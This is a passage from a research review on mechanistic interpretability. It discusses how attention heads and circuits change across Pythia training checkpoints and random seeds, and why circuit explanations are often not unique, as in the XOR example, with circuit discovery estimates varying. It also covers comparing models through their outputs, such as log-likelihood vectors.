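| 410M | 3,000 | 0.722 | −0.25 |
| 410M | 143,000 | 0.336 | −2.11 |

In the 410-million-parameter model, the head's attention to the second mention of the repeated name fell by more than half after step 3,000, while its direct effect grew more than eightfold. Relative to that attention, the effect became about 18 times as large. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns would have wrongly concluded that the head was losing its role.

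The direct effect is the projection of the head's output onto the direction that raises the repeated name's score. This projection can change without a matching change in the model's predictions. The whole residual stream might have grown, and the final normalisation would then cancel part of the apparent increase. Adding the same vector to every token's output direction would also change the projection, but not the model's probabilities. Comparing the two names' scores after normalisation would avoid both problems.

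A causal test gives firmer evidence for the final checkpoint. Replacing the 410M head's output there reduced the preference for the correct name by 1.76 logits (the model's raw scores). Dahiya and Blondin point out that they chose the head because this effect was large, so its size isn't independent confirmation. Repeating the test at step 3,000 would show whether the head's causal effect had grown as much as the projection.

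Two other experiments show that the head learned something new. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the head's output at step 2,000 by 16, the 160M and 410M models still preferred the repeated name. Copying the head's final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' preference for the correct name at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. Copying eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%.

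The transplant's success also suggests that the residual stream kept much of its orientation as training continued after the early checkpoint, consistent with the partial rotation that McCann measured in Pythia-70m. If the stream had rotated to an unrelated orientation, the transplanted head would have read and written in the wrong directions.

### One head, two labels

Dahiya and Blondin also chose heads early in training and tracked them through later checkpoints. At step 2,000, they found 21 heads in Pythia-160m that pushed the model towards the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages increased the model's preference for the correct name by 0.80 logits. When they changed only the name that the heads read at its first mention, the original name's score fell by 2.0 logits and the substitute's rose by 2.3, which shows that the heads were copying names. Later in training,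 the same group of heads began to help the model. They could still have been copying names, because whether copying helps depends on what the rest of the model does.

The 21 heads include head 6 in layer 4, which had just become a name-mover by Tigges and colleagues' test. At step 2,000, it was among the five heads that pushed hardest towards the wrong name. The copy score couldn't show this, because it doesn't measure which name a head copies.

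Head 9 in layer 5, which Tigges and colleagues call the main successor head, was also among those five. The two labels come from different tests, and a head can have both. A head that loses its successor score may therefore still have another function.

### Attention changes during fine-tuning

The gap between attention and importance also appears in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured the KL divergence between each row of the original and new attention patterns and averaged it over the heads in each layer. They also identified the 400 most important connections for each task in the fine-tuned model, which were enough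 to keep at least 90% of its performance. The layers whose attention changed most were mostly not the ones with the most important components.

KL divergence measures how much attention changed, even if the change had no effect on the head's output. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average divergences were between about 7 and 10. Changing a row of attention weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives only 1.76 nats, so these heads must have almost stopped attending to tokens they previously attended to. Some of those tokens may have contributed little to the output, as is the case for [SEP] markers in BERT.

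Li and colleagues measured importance only after fine-tuning, so their result shows that a large change in attention is a poor guide to where a network performs a task, but not that the change had no effect.

### Following a head without naming its role

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, developed a measure that doesn't require a role label. It holds the rest of the network fixed and considers all the nearby settings of one head's weights. If V(ε) is the volume of settings that change the loss by less than ε, the coefficient is

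λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2)/V(ε)], as ε approaches 0

Suppose the loss rises as v² when one weight moves a distance v from its best value. The volume is then 2√ε, and halving ε divides it by √2, so λ is ½. Each additional weight that the loss constrains independently in this way adds ½, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. In the two-weight network that computes 6x, only the product of the weights matters, so λ is still ½. Directions that leave the function unchanged therefore add nothing to λ. M and N cannot change λ either, because they multiply both volumes by the same factor.

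In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate λ by perturbing the weights at random and measuring the average rise in loss. They keep the perturbations small by pulling the weights back towards their starting point. The strength of this pull depends on the distance from that point, which M and N can stretch, so M and N can change the estimate even though they don't change the exact coefficient.

They applied the measure to a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no neurons. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched head types that Wang and colleagues had identified separately. In the second layer, heads with high coefficients tended to memorise common sequences of tokens, while heads with low coefficients followed simple rules, such as matching brackets. Two induction heads had nearly identical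 coefficients on general text but different ones on code. Removing each head in turn confirmed that one was more involved in patterns with punctuation and special characters.

These curves show heads specialising, but not whether they exchange roles, because each curve has one label for the whole run. The estimates also assume that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ordering of the estimates more than their values.

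### How much of the change could be noise?

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues measured the circuit's overlap with earlier circuits and with the final one, again dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in either. The circuits gradually became more like the final one, but components kept entering and leaving the circuit, especially in the smaller models, and the number of components sometimes fluctuated considerably.

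Some of this turnover could come from the search itself. Suppose 30 components clearly belong to a circuit and another 20 are borderline, each with a 50% chance of being included. Two searches of the same network would on average share 35 components out of about 45 found in total, an overlap of 0.78. The same overlap between two checkpoints would therefore not be evidence of change. When Tigges and colleagues weighted connections by importance, the similarity curves became smoother, as we would expect if many of the changes involved borderline components. Changes in circuit size also reduce the overlap. If a circuit grows from 20 components to 40 while keeping the original 20, the overlap is only 0.5.

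Researchers could measure this noise by repeating the search at one checkpoint with new sentences. Differences between checkpoints would be evidence of change only if they were larger than the differences between these repeated searches. Even then, a different circuit might not mean a different computation, because one network can contain several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour.

The name-mover head in layer 4 lost its role abruptly and early in training, so noise is unlikely to explain the change. The successor role moved near the end of training, which leaves fewer checkpoints to confirm that the change lasted. But both cases suggest that a function can move within the model even when the model still performs the task. The strength of a head's contribution is also unstable, and attention can wrongly indicate whether that strength is rising or falling, as it did in Pythia-410M.

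The algorithm appears more stable, although the evidence comes from one simple task. Tigges and colleagues tested it only after every kind of head in the circuit had appeared. Dahiya and Blondin found that at step 2,000, heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it was almost inactive. This difference in the computation also changed the model's answers.

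## Do separately trained copies of a model develop the same attention heads?

Most published circuits come from one trained copy of one model. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models train, points out that someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically doesn't know whether it exists in a copy trained from another seed.

Heads in separately trained copies can't be matched by number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If head 3 in layer 4 attends to the previous token in one copy, there is no reason to expect head 3 in layer 4 of another copy to do the same. Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that layer numbers, unlike head numbers, are not arbitrary.

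Weights are also hard to compare between copies because the copies' internal coordinates differ by a large rotation. Attention patterns avoid this problem because their rows and columns correspond to tokens, which are the same for every copy that reads the same sentence. For example, the entry in row 5 and column 2 is the fraction of the fifth token's attention that goes to the second token. A researcher therefore only has to work out which heads to compare.

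### Scoring heads by their best match

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* makes this comparison for 26 configurations of GPT-style models. Of these, 24 combine 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, the presence or absence of neurons, and training with Adam or AdamW (Adam with weight decay). The researchers trained 50 copies of each on 2 billion tokens. The other two are 12-layer models, one for each optimiser, with five copies each trained on 9 billion tokens. The score for a head takes four steps:

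1. Choose one copy as the anchor, and run it and another copy on the same 100 prompts.
2. Compare the anchor's head with every head in the same layer of the other copy. For each pair, write out the two attention patterns as long lists of numbers, compute their cosine similarity, and average it over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which identifies the best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other copies and average the best-match scores.

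In the 8-layer, 8-head models with neurons, trained with Adam, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Scores fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. AdamW raised the scores in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without neurons, but hardly changed their prediction error.

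### How high would unrelated heads score?

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Taking the best match raises the score even if no head has a true counterpart. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of 8 candidates would then average about 0.71, the best of 16 about 0.76, and the best of 64 about 0.85. The study found slightly higher scores when it let heads match across all layers, and it attributes the rise to the larger pool. Pool size can't explain the dip in the middle layers, though, because every layer of a model has the same number of heads.

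The dip in the middle layers could partly reflect how alike the heads are within a single copy, where heads in the early and late layers had similar patterns and those in the middle layers were the most distinct. If all eight heads in a layer had nearly the same pattern, each would closely match a head in any other copy, whatever the heads did with the information. Several heads can also share one match, so if the anchor has two previous-token heads and the other copy has only one, both get a high score. But a distinctive head with an exact counterpart would still score close to 1, so the dip does show that many middle-layer heads have no exact counterpart.

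Scores fall on longer prompts partly because of arithmetic, since short prompts make different heads look alike. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token, their patterns agree only in the first two rows, because the first position can attend only to itself and the second position's previous token is the first token. Their cosine similarity is 2/n for n tokens, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. The fall in scores therefore doesn't have to mean that copies diverge more on longer text.

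Which text is used probably matters less than how long it is. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) summarised each head's attention in 67 models. Summaries from two halves of a document collection had a rank correlation of 0.99 within a model, but only 0.37 between models of different architectures. Those models also differed in size and training data, so the 0.37 does not estimate variation between seeds.

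AdamW might raise the similarity scores without making training more reproducible. Its weight decay shrinks the query and key weights, which tends to spread attention more evenly, and two perfectly even patterns have a similarity of 1 even if the heads have different roles. Comparing how sharply the Adam and AdamW models attend would test this. The learning rate also differed in the 12-layer comparison (0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW), so the 8-layer results are better evidence about weight decay.

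### What explains the unstable layers?

The study tested for properties associated with instability and found that layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. Each correlation between query weight size and head stability in the 2-layer models uses only two points, so it must be 1 or −1. In the other 18 configurations, every correlation was negative, from −0.03 to −0.96. With four layers, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the eight 4-layer configurations meets that threshold. The consistent sign suggests a relationship, but both quantities vary with depth, so neither need cause the other.

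The size of W_Q is also a poor measure, because scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor changes it without changing the attention pattern. It may be a proxy for the size of the QK product, which helps determine how sharply a head attends. If so, that would explain the correlation, because when heads differ, sharp patterns overlap less than diffuse ones and so have lower best-match scores.

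For the residual stream, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each pair of activations is within each copy, then compares those similarities between copies. Rotating a copy's coordinates doesn't change the score. The residual stream scored higher than the heads, and the researchers suggest that this helps explain why copies with different heads behave alike. But the two scores are on different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 for the stream and a best-match similarity of 0.7 for the heads don't show that the stream is more stable.

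The finding that unstable heads matter more in later layers comes from removing each head of the anchor copy and measuring how much the copy's predictions got worse. Each correlation covers the heads of one layer. With eight heads, a correlation would have to be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and these correlations were small.

### Similar patterns, different effects

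Two heads can have identical attention patterns but opposite effects, for example if both attend to the same name while one copies it to the output and the other suppresses it. The similarity score can also be low when the outputs are identical. In the earlier three-token example, the patterns (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gave the same output, but their cosine similarity is 0.70, the same as the average in the least stable layer.

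*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that promoted them. Its method worked less well when it scored a head by attention alone than when it also considered the head's output, which is some evidence that leaving out the output matters.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared effects between seeds. The researchers tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in seed on completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The researchers then replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their outputs on a different sentence and counted how often the model's answer changed to match that sentence.

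In each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads reached the required 90% success rate. No pair did in GPT-2 small, which needed three heads. When the required rate was 95%, some of the seed models needed two heads and others three. Whether the five models looked alike therefore depended on the threshold, and a pair that succeeded 94% of the time in one model and 96% in another would produce this difference. The count also doesn't show whether the pairs are in the same layers or attend to the same words.

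### Five senses of "the same circuit"

Whether two copies have the same circuit depends on what they have to share. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the paper on which Trott's essay is based, distinguishes five senses. It tests two of them on previous-token heads:

| Sense | What the two circuits share | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
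| Functional | What they do for the model | Not tested |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Very similar |
| Positional | Which layer they are in, or how deep | Varied |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | Not tested |
| Configurational | Their region of weight space or activation space | Not tested |

Trott regards the functional sense as the minimum for calling two circuits the same and the others as additional evidence. The configurational sense needs particular care because weights that compute the same function can lie far apart. A shared region therefore means little unless the researcher first aligns the copies or uses quantities that no symmetry changes.

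Trott gave English stories to nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured each head's average attention to the previous token:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence. The score for each model and checkpoint is the highest among all its heads. Strong previous-token attention emerged at around step 1,000 in every model size, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single smooth curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.95). The curves of same-size models trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes.

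The agreement is less precise than these figures suggest. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, when most scores were still low, and the other four come from later, when they were high. Any curve that rises at about the right time would fit these data well. But a seed that developed its head at step 10,000 would have stood out, and no seed did. The regular timing could come from the shared text, the shared training schedule or the usefulness of knowing the previous token, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

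Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Some of this would happen even if individual heads learned the same way at every size, because Pythia-410m has 384 heads and Pythia-14m has only 24. The highest of 384 scores will usually rise sooner and be higher than the highest of 24.

The heads' position was less consistent: in Pythia-14m, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Because the layers differ, this is a real difference in structure and not a relabelling of heads. However, the position results did not hold up when Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the token itself, although the timing results did.

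### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

A follow-up study also found regular timing and varied positions. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help determine the meaning of words such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the model's vectors for the word in pairs of sentences and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They also measured how much each head attended from "lamb" to the word before it.

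Across nine seeds of Pythia-14m and all 154 checkpoints, both measures changed sharply at similar times, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

That result may not be independent of the previous-token study. Both used the same nine seeds, and the informative word in these sentences is always the previous token, so an ordinary previous-token head would score well. In the main Pythia-14m run, which was not one of the nine, Rivière and Trott found that head 2 in layer 3 gave "marinated" and similar words 76% of its attention on average, more than it gave to previous tokens in general. But when they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", which was now the previous token, while head 1 in the same layer still attended to "friendly".

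They didn't repeat this test or the head-disabling experiments on the other seeds. In the main run, disabling the two layer-3 heads reduced performance more than disabling other heads in the layer, by an average of 21% of the intact model's performance. In Pythia-410m, the equivalent difference was below 1%, and it disappeared in the layer that best predicted people's ratings. So the evidence that these heads contribute to resolving ambiguity comes mostly from one small model, while the evidence from seeds concerns only where and when heads attend.

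### What can seeds reveal about checkpoints?

Differences between copies don't imply that any copy changed during training. One run could develop a previous-token head in layer 3 by step 2,000, another could develop one in layer 4, and both heads could stay in those layers until training ended. Different initial weights are a plausible reason for such a split. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied small, simplified transformers that could solve a task with any of several circuits. The initial weights determined which circuit developed, with sharp boundaries between the starting points that led to each one. If this also holds for Pythia, whose seeds differ in their training batches as well, seeds could vary a great deal without any drift during training.

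Agreement between copies doesn't rule out drift either. Heads in the same layer could swap roles throughout training, and the finished copies would still have perfect best-match scores if each layer ended with the same set of patterns.

Two studies looked for changes within a single training run. Rivière and Trott followed the main Pythia-14m model and found that disabling head 1 in layer 3 did more harm earlier in training, while disabling head 2 did more harm later. They call this "passing the baton" and describe the finding as preliminary. He et al. followed a language model through the second half of its training and found that the number of heads needed at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back while the model's accuracy held steady. They found the same range between seeds, and both results have the same weakness, since a small change in success rate can cross the threshold.

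Comparing seeds is more useful for finding out whether a change is typical. For example, the name-mover head in Pythia-160m lost its role. If name-movers in the other nine runs lost theirs at a similar point in training, something the runs share, such as the architecture or the training schedule, probably caused it. If none did, the loss would look like a chance event in that one run.

Separately trained copies also provide a scale for judging drift between checkpoints of one run. A researcher could apply the best-match score to two checkpoints, first comparing each head with its own earlier pattern, which isn't possible across copies. If heads had a similarity of 0.95 with their own earlier patterns and 0.70 with their best matches in other copies, they would have kept most of what distinguishes one copy from another. If a head resembled a neighbouring head's earlier pattern more closely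 than its own, the two might have exchanged roles, and the researcher could then check whether their effects had moved as well.

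## Can one behaviour have several equally valid internal explanations?

Even when we study a single trained network with fixed weights and can record every intermediate value, several explanations of how it does a task may pass all the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by training networks small enough to search exhaustively and counting the explanations that passed.

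### Two strategies and their tests

One strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. For an explanation made of logic gates, researchers choose a cut-off for each neuron and read activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. The interpretation is consistent if each neuron's gate, applied to the 0s and 1s of the neurons that feed it, always gives that neuron's own 0 or 1.

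The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes u = (a OR b) and v = NOT (a AND b), then outputs u AND v. To test whether a neuron represents u, researchers run the network on one input, record the neuron's value and insert it into a run on another input. If u comes from (1, 1) and v from (0, 0), both are 1, so the algorithm outputs 1, although it normally outputs 0 for (1, 1) and for (0, 0). If the neuron represents u, the network should also output 1 after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs (here there are 16) for which the algorithm and the network agree after the swap.

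### Counting explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It contained 85 circuits with zero error, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

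In another network of the same size, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They also tested 56 formulas for XOR. IIA ruled out most of them, but four had perfect mappings.

One of those 59 circuits shows what the explanations disagree about. It uses two neurons from the first hidden layer, h₁ and h₂, and two from the second, g₁ and g₂. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of it, and their cut-offs imply these activations:

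| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | g₁ | g₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 | 1 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 | 0 |

With a cut-off of −0.003, h₁ computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, it computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The same choice exists for h₂. Three of the 24 interpretations are:

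- h₁ is NAND, h₂ is NOR, g₁ is "h₁ implies h₂", and the output is NOT g₁.
- h₁ is NOR, h₂ is NAND, g₁ is "h₂ implies h₁", and the output is NOT g₁.
- h₁ is NAND, h₂ is NOR, g₂ is "h₁ and not h₂", and the output copies g₂.

These interpretations differ on which neuron computes NAND and on whether the output depends on g₁ or g₂. But the total of 24 overstates how much they differ. It counts two interpretations separately even if they differ only in what a later gate would do when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. Merging interpretations that match on every neuron's value for each of the four inputs leaves only six. The choice between NAND and NOR is also partly an artefact of forcing each neuron to be 0 or 1, because h₁ has three levels that track how many inputs are 1. The count of 114,230 probably contains many near-duplicates like those merged here.

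### Would better tests leave only one?

Stricter tests would narrow the set of explanations. In this circuit, a researcher could change g₁ while holding g₂ fixed and see whether the output changes. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to cover all the network's states and requires a justification for leaving any component out. They don't think choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because using one more neuron doesn't make an explanation wrong, and sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. IIA already involves interventions, and several algorithms still passed it, so stricter tests might also leave more than one explanation.

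Another objection is that tiny networks exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a circuit has to match the network on very few cases to count as an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, then did not change significantly as more gates were added. More demanding behaviour therefore seems to rule out some explanations.

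Larger networks had more explanations, however. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network. But those last layers had only three neurons each, so this result is weak evidence about whether wide layers have the same problem.

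A third reply is that we may not need a unique explanation, as long as each one lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but predict the same motions. Any of the interpretations of the XOR network predicts its answers, but to change an answer by editing one neuron, we need to know whether the output depends on g₁ or g₂. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* similarly argues that practical success in a test justifies wider use of an explanation only if the test rules out rival explanations that would fail elsewhere.

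### How much do circuits vary in language models?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers score the connections and keep the most important ones, as Tigges and colleagues did in Pythia. A popular way to compute the scores, EAP-IG, changes the input gradually from a corrupted sentence to the original and averages the gradients along the way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the result varies in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three familiar tasks: indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement and completing a year. Overlap again means shared connections as a fraction of all those in either circuit:

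| What changed | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Paraphrasing seems to matter less than resampling, but the rows aren't fully comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Circuits for that task had errors of about 0.75 in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

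The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. The researchers tried seven configurations on the same Llama model. For the task about years, six of the resulting circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20. Yet one of those six, with 10 connections, shared only three of them with the most typical circuit, which had 28 (an overlap of 0.086). These circuits are a realistic counterpart to the XOR result, since very different circuits reproduced the behaviour about equally well.

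The results for indirect-object identification are much weaker evidence because, although the circuits varied a great deal, none of them was a good explanation. They had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs.

Estimation error also causes some of the variation. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, often gave scores that varied by more than their average. The researchers say this much instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

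A better estimator can remove some of the noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) modified EAP-IG to weight each gradient in proportion to how much the activation changes at that step. Circuits found from separate samples of 1,000 sentences then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, and their accuracy was comparable.

But their method also gave different circuits for different sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no connections with circuits from the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the templates activate different circuits, and that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task. Low overlap alone can't establish this, because two circuits that share few connections might each work on both groups of sentences.

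### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

A transfer test addresses this by running a circuit on inputs other than those used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict D. The researchers built sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, using ACDC, which removes connections that barely affect the output.

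Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits extracted from the same band with fresh tokens overlapped only slightly more, at 0.39 to 0.79. Adding the connections found in only one band to those found in every condition improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In models larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

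Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks from a set of interchangeable circuits that all implement the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests distinguished these two mechanisms.

The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92% accurate on more common ones, but those found with more common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the rare-token circuits being larger. They didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

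Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small and two larger models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit transferred to the other variant. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

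Some of the one-way failures may be noise. Rai and colleagues counted a failure when a circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from resampling the test examples. This allows for noise in testing a circuit but not for noise in finding it, which is often large. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total.

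The two studies can both be right, because they changed different things. Copying a rare token plausibly takes the same steps as copying a common one, whereas finding the eighth object in a list may take different steps from finding the first. Both studies also suggest that the overlap between circuits is a poor indicator of whether they share a mechanism. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred and 0.55 when only one did.

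Rai and colleagues also found the reverse problem, in which one circuit combines two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit failed on the box task, and the box circuit did poorly on addition. Yet a single circuit found from a mixture of the two tasks recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box task. This circuit shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

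One proposed method for separating mechanisms groups examples by which connections matter for each before looking for circuits. In four of the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this method found circuits that clearly specialised in different variants, while random grouping showed a boundary in two. The method didn't consistently beat random grouping on the other pairs.

### Saying what the evidence leaves open

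*Causality is Key* proposes that researchers specify three things when making a claim about a network's internals: the quantity they are estimating (the estimand), the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence can't distinguish (the equivalence class). In the XOR circuit, the quantity could be the effect of g₁ on the output. The intervention would be to replace g₁'s value with its value from another input while holding g₂ fixed. The result could show whether the output depends on g₁ but would leave open whether to describe h₁ as NAND or NOR.

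How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose. The paper suggests that steering a model towards a concept may only require finding a group of dimensions that contains it, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying individual elements. It also argues that researchers often move from "this circuit produces the behaviour" to "this is the circuit for the behaviour" without ruling out other circuits. In its pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The ratings depended partly on verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely, so this doesn't mean half of the findings are wrong.

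Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want authors to state the assumptions needed to identify their explanation, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they chose to audit had a section on these assumptions, and a further audit of 30 papers gave the same result.

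When several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, a search may return a different one at each checkpoint. If the circuits found at steps 10,000 and 40,000 overlap little, a researcher can check for this by running the earlier circuit's connections in the later model. If those connections reproduce the behaviour as well as the later circuit does, the low overlap is not evidence that the computation has changed.

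## Why do some authors compare checkpoints by their outputs instead?

A researcher who finds that two checkpoints differ internally has to rule out relabelling before concluding that the computation changed. Comparing outputs avoids this problem because symmetries don't change a network's outputs. The two small ReLU networks described earlier have different weights, but any distance computed only from their outputs is exactly zero.

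Researchers who compare outputs don't need to align the networks first, which helps because a search for an alignment can fail even when a good one exists. They can also compare models whose weights don't correspond entry by entry. Pythia-410m and Pythia-6.9b have different numbers of layers and matrices of different sizes, and some language models have no attention heads, but all of them assign probabilities to text. If two checkpoints give the same sentence different probabilities, they compute different functions, so relabelling can't explain the difference.

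Some output measures are very simple, such as the comparison between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that Manna and colleagues used. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026) followed language models through further training on medical text and counted how often each token appeared in their responses. It compared each checkpoint's token frequencies P with those of the original model, P₀:

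JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(P₀‖M), where M = ½(P + P₀)

The measure is 0 if the two models use tokens with identical frequencies and 1 bit if they share no tokens. At every model size, most of the change came within about the first 2 billion tokens of further training, and then the measure levelled off. But it ignores word order, so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same response. A more sensitive measure would use the probability that each model assigns to a whole text.

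### Log-likelihood vectors

Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, proposed such a measure and used it to compare 1,018 models. It has four steps:

1. Choose N texts and run every model on all of them. For each text, add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. The N totals form the model's log-likelihood vector ℓ.
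2. Subtract each model's average over the texts from its own vector.
3. For each text, subtract the average over the models. The result is the model's coordinates, q.
4. Estimate the KL divergence between models i and j from 2·KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖²/N.

Here is an invented example with two checkpoints and four texts:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | −102 | −95 | −88 | −115 | −100 |
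| Later checkpoint | −100 | −95 | −90 | −115 | −100 |
| Difference | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

After both subtractions, the earlier checkpoint's coordinates are (−1, 0, 1, 0) and the later one's are (1, 0, −1, 0). Their squared distance is 4 + 4 = 8, which is 2 when divided by the four texts. The KL divergence is about half that, or 1 nat per text. The third step makes the coordinates easier to interpret but doesn't affect the distance, because it subtracts the same vector from every model's coordinates.

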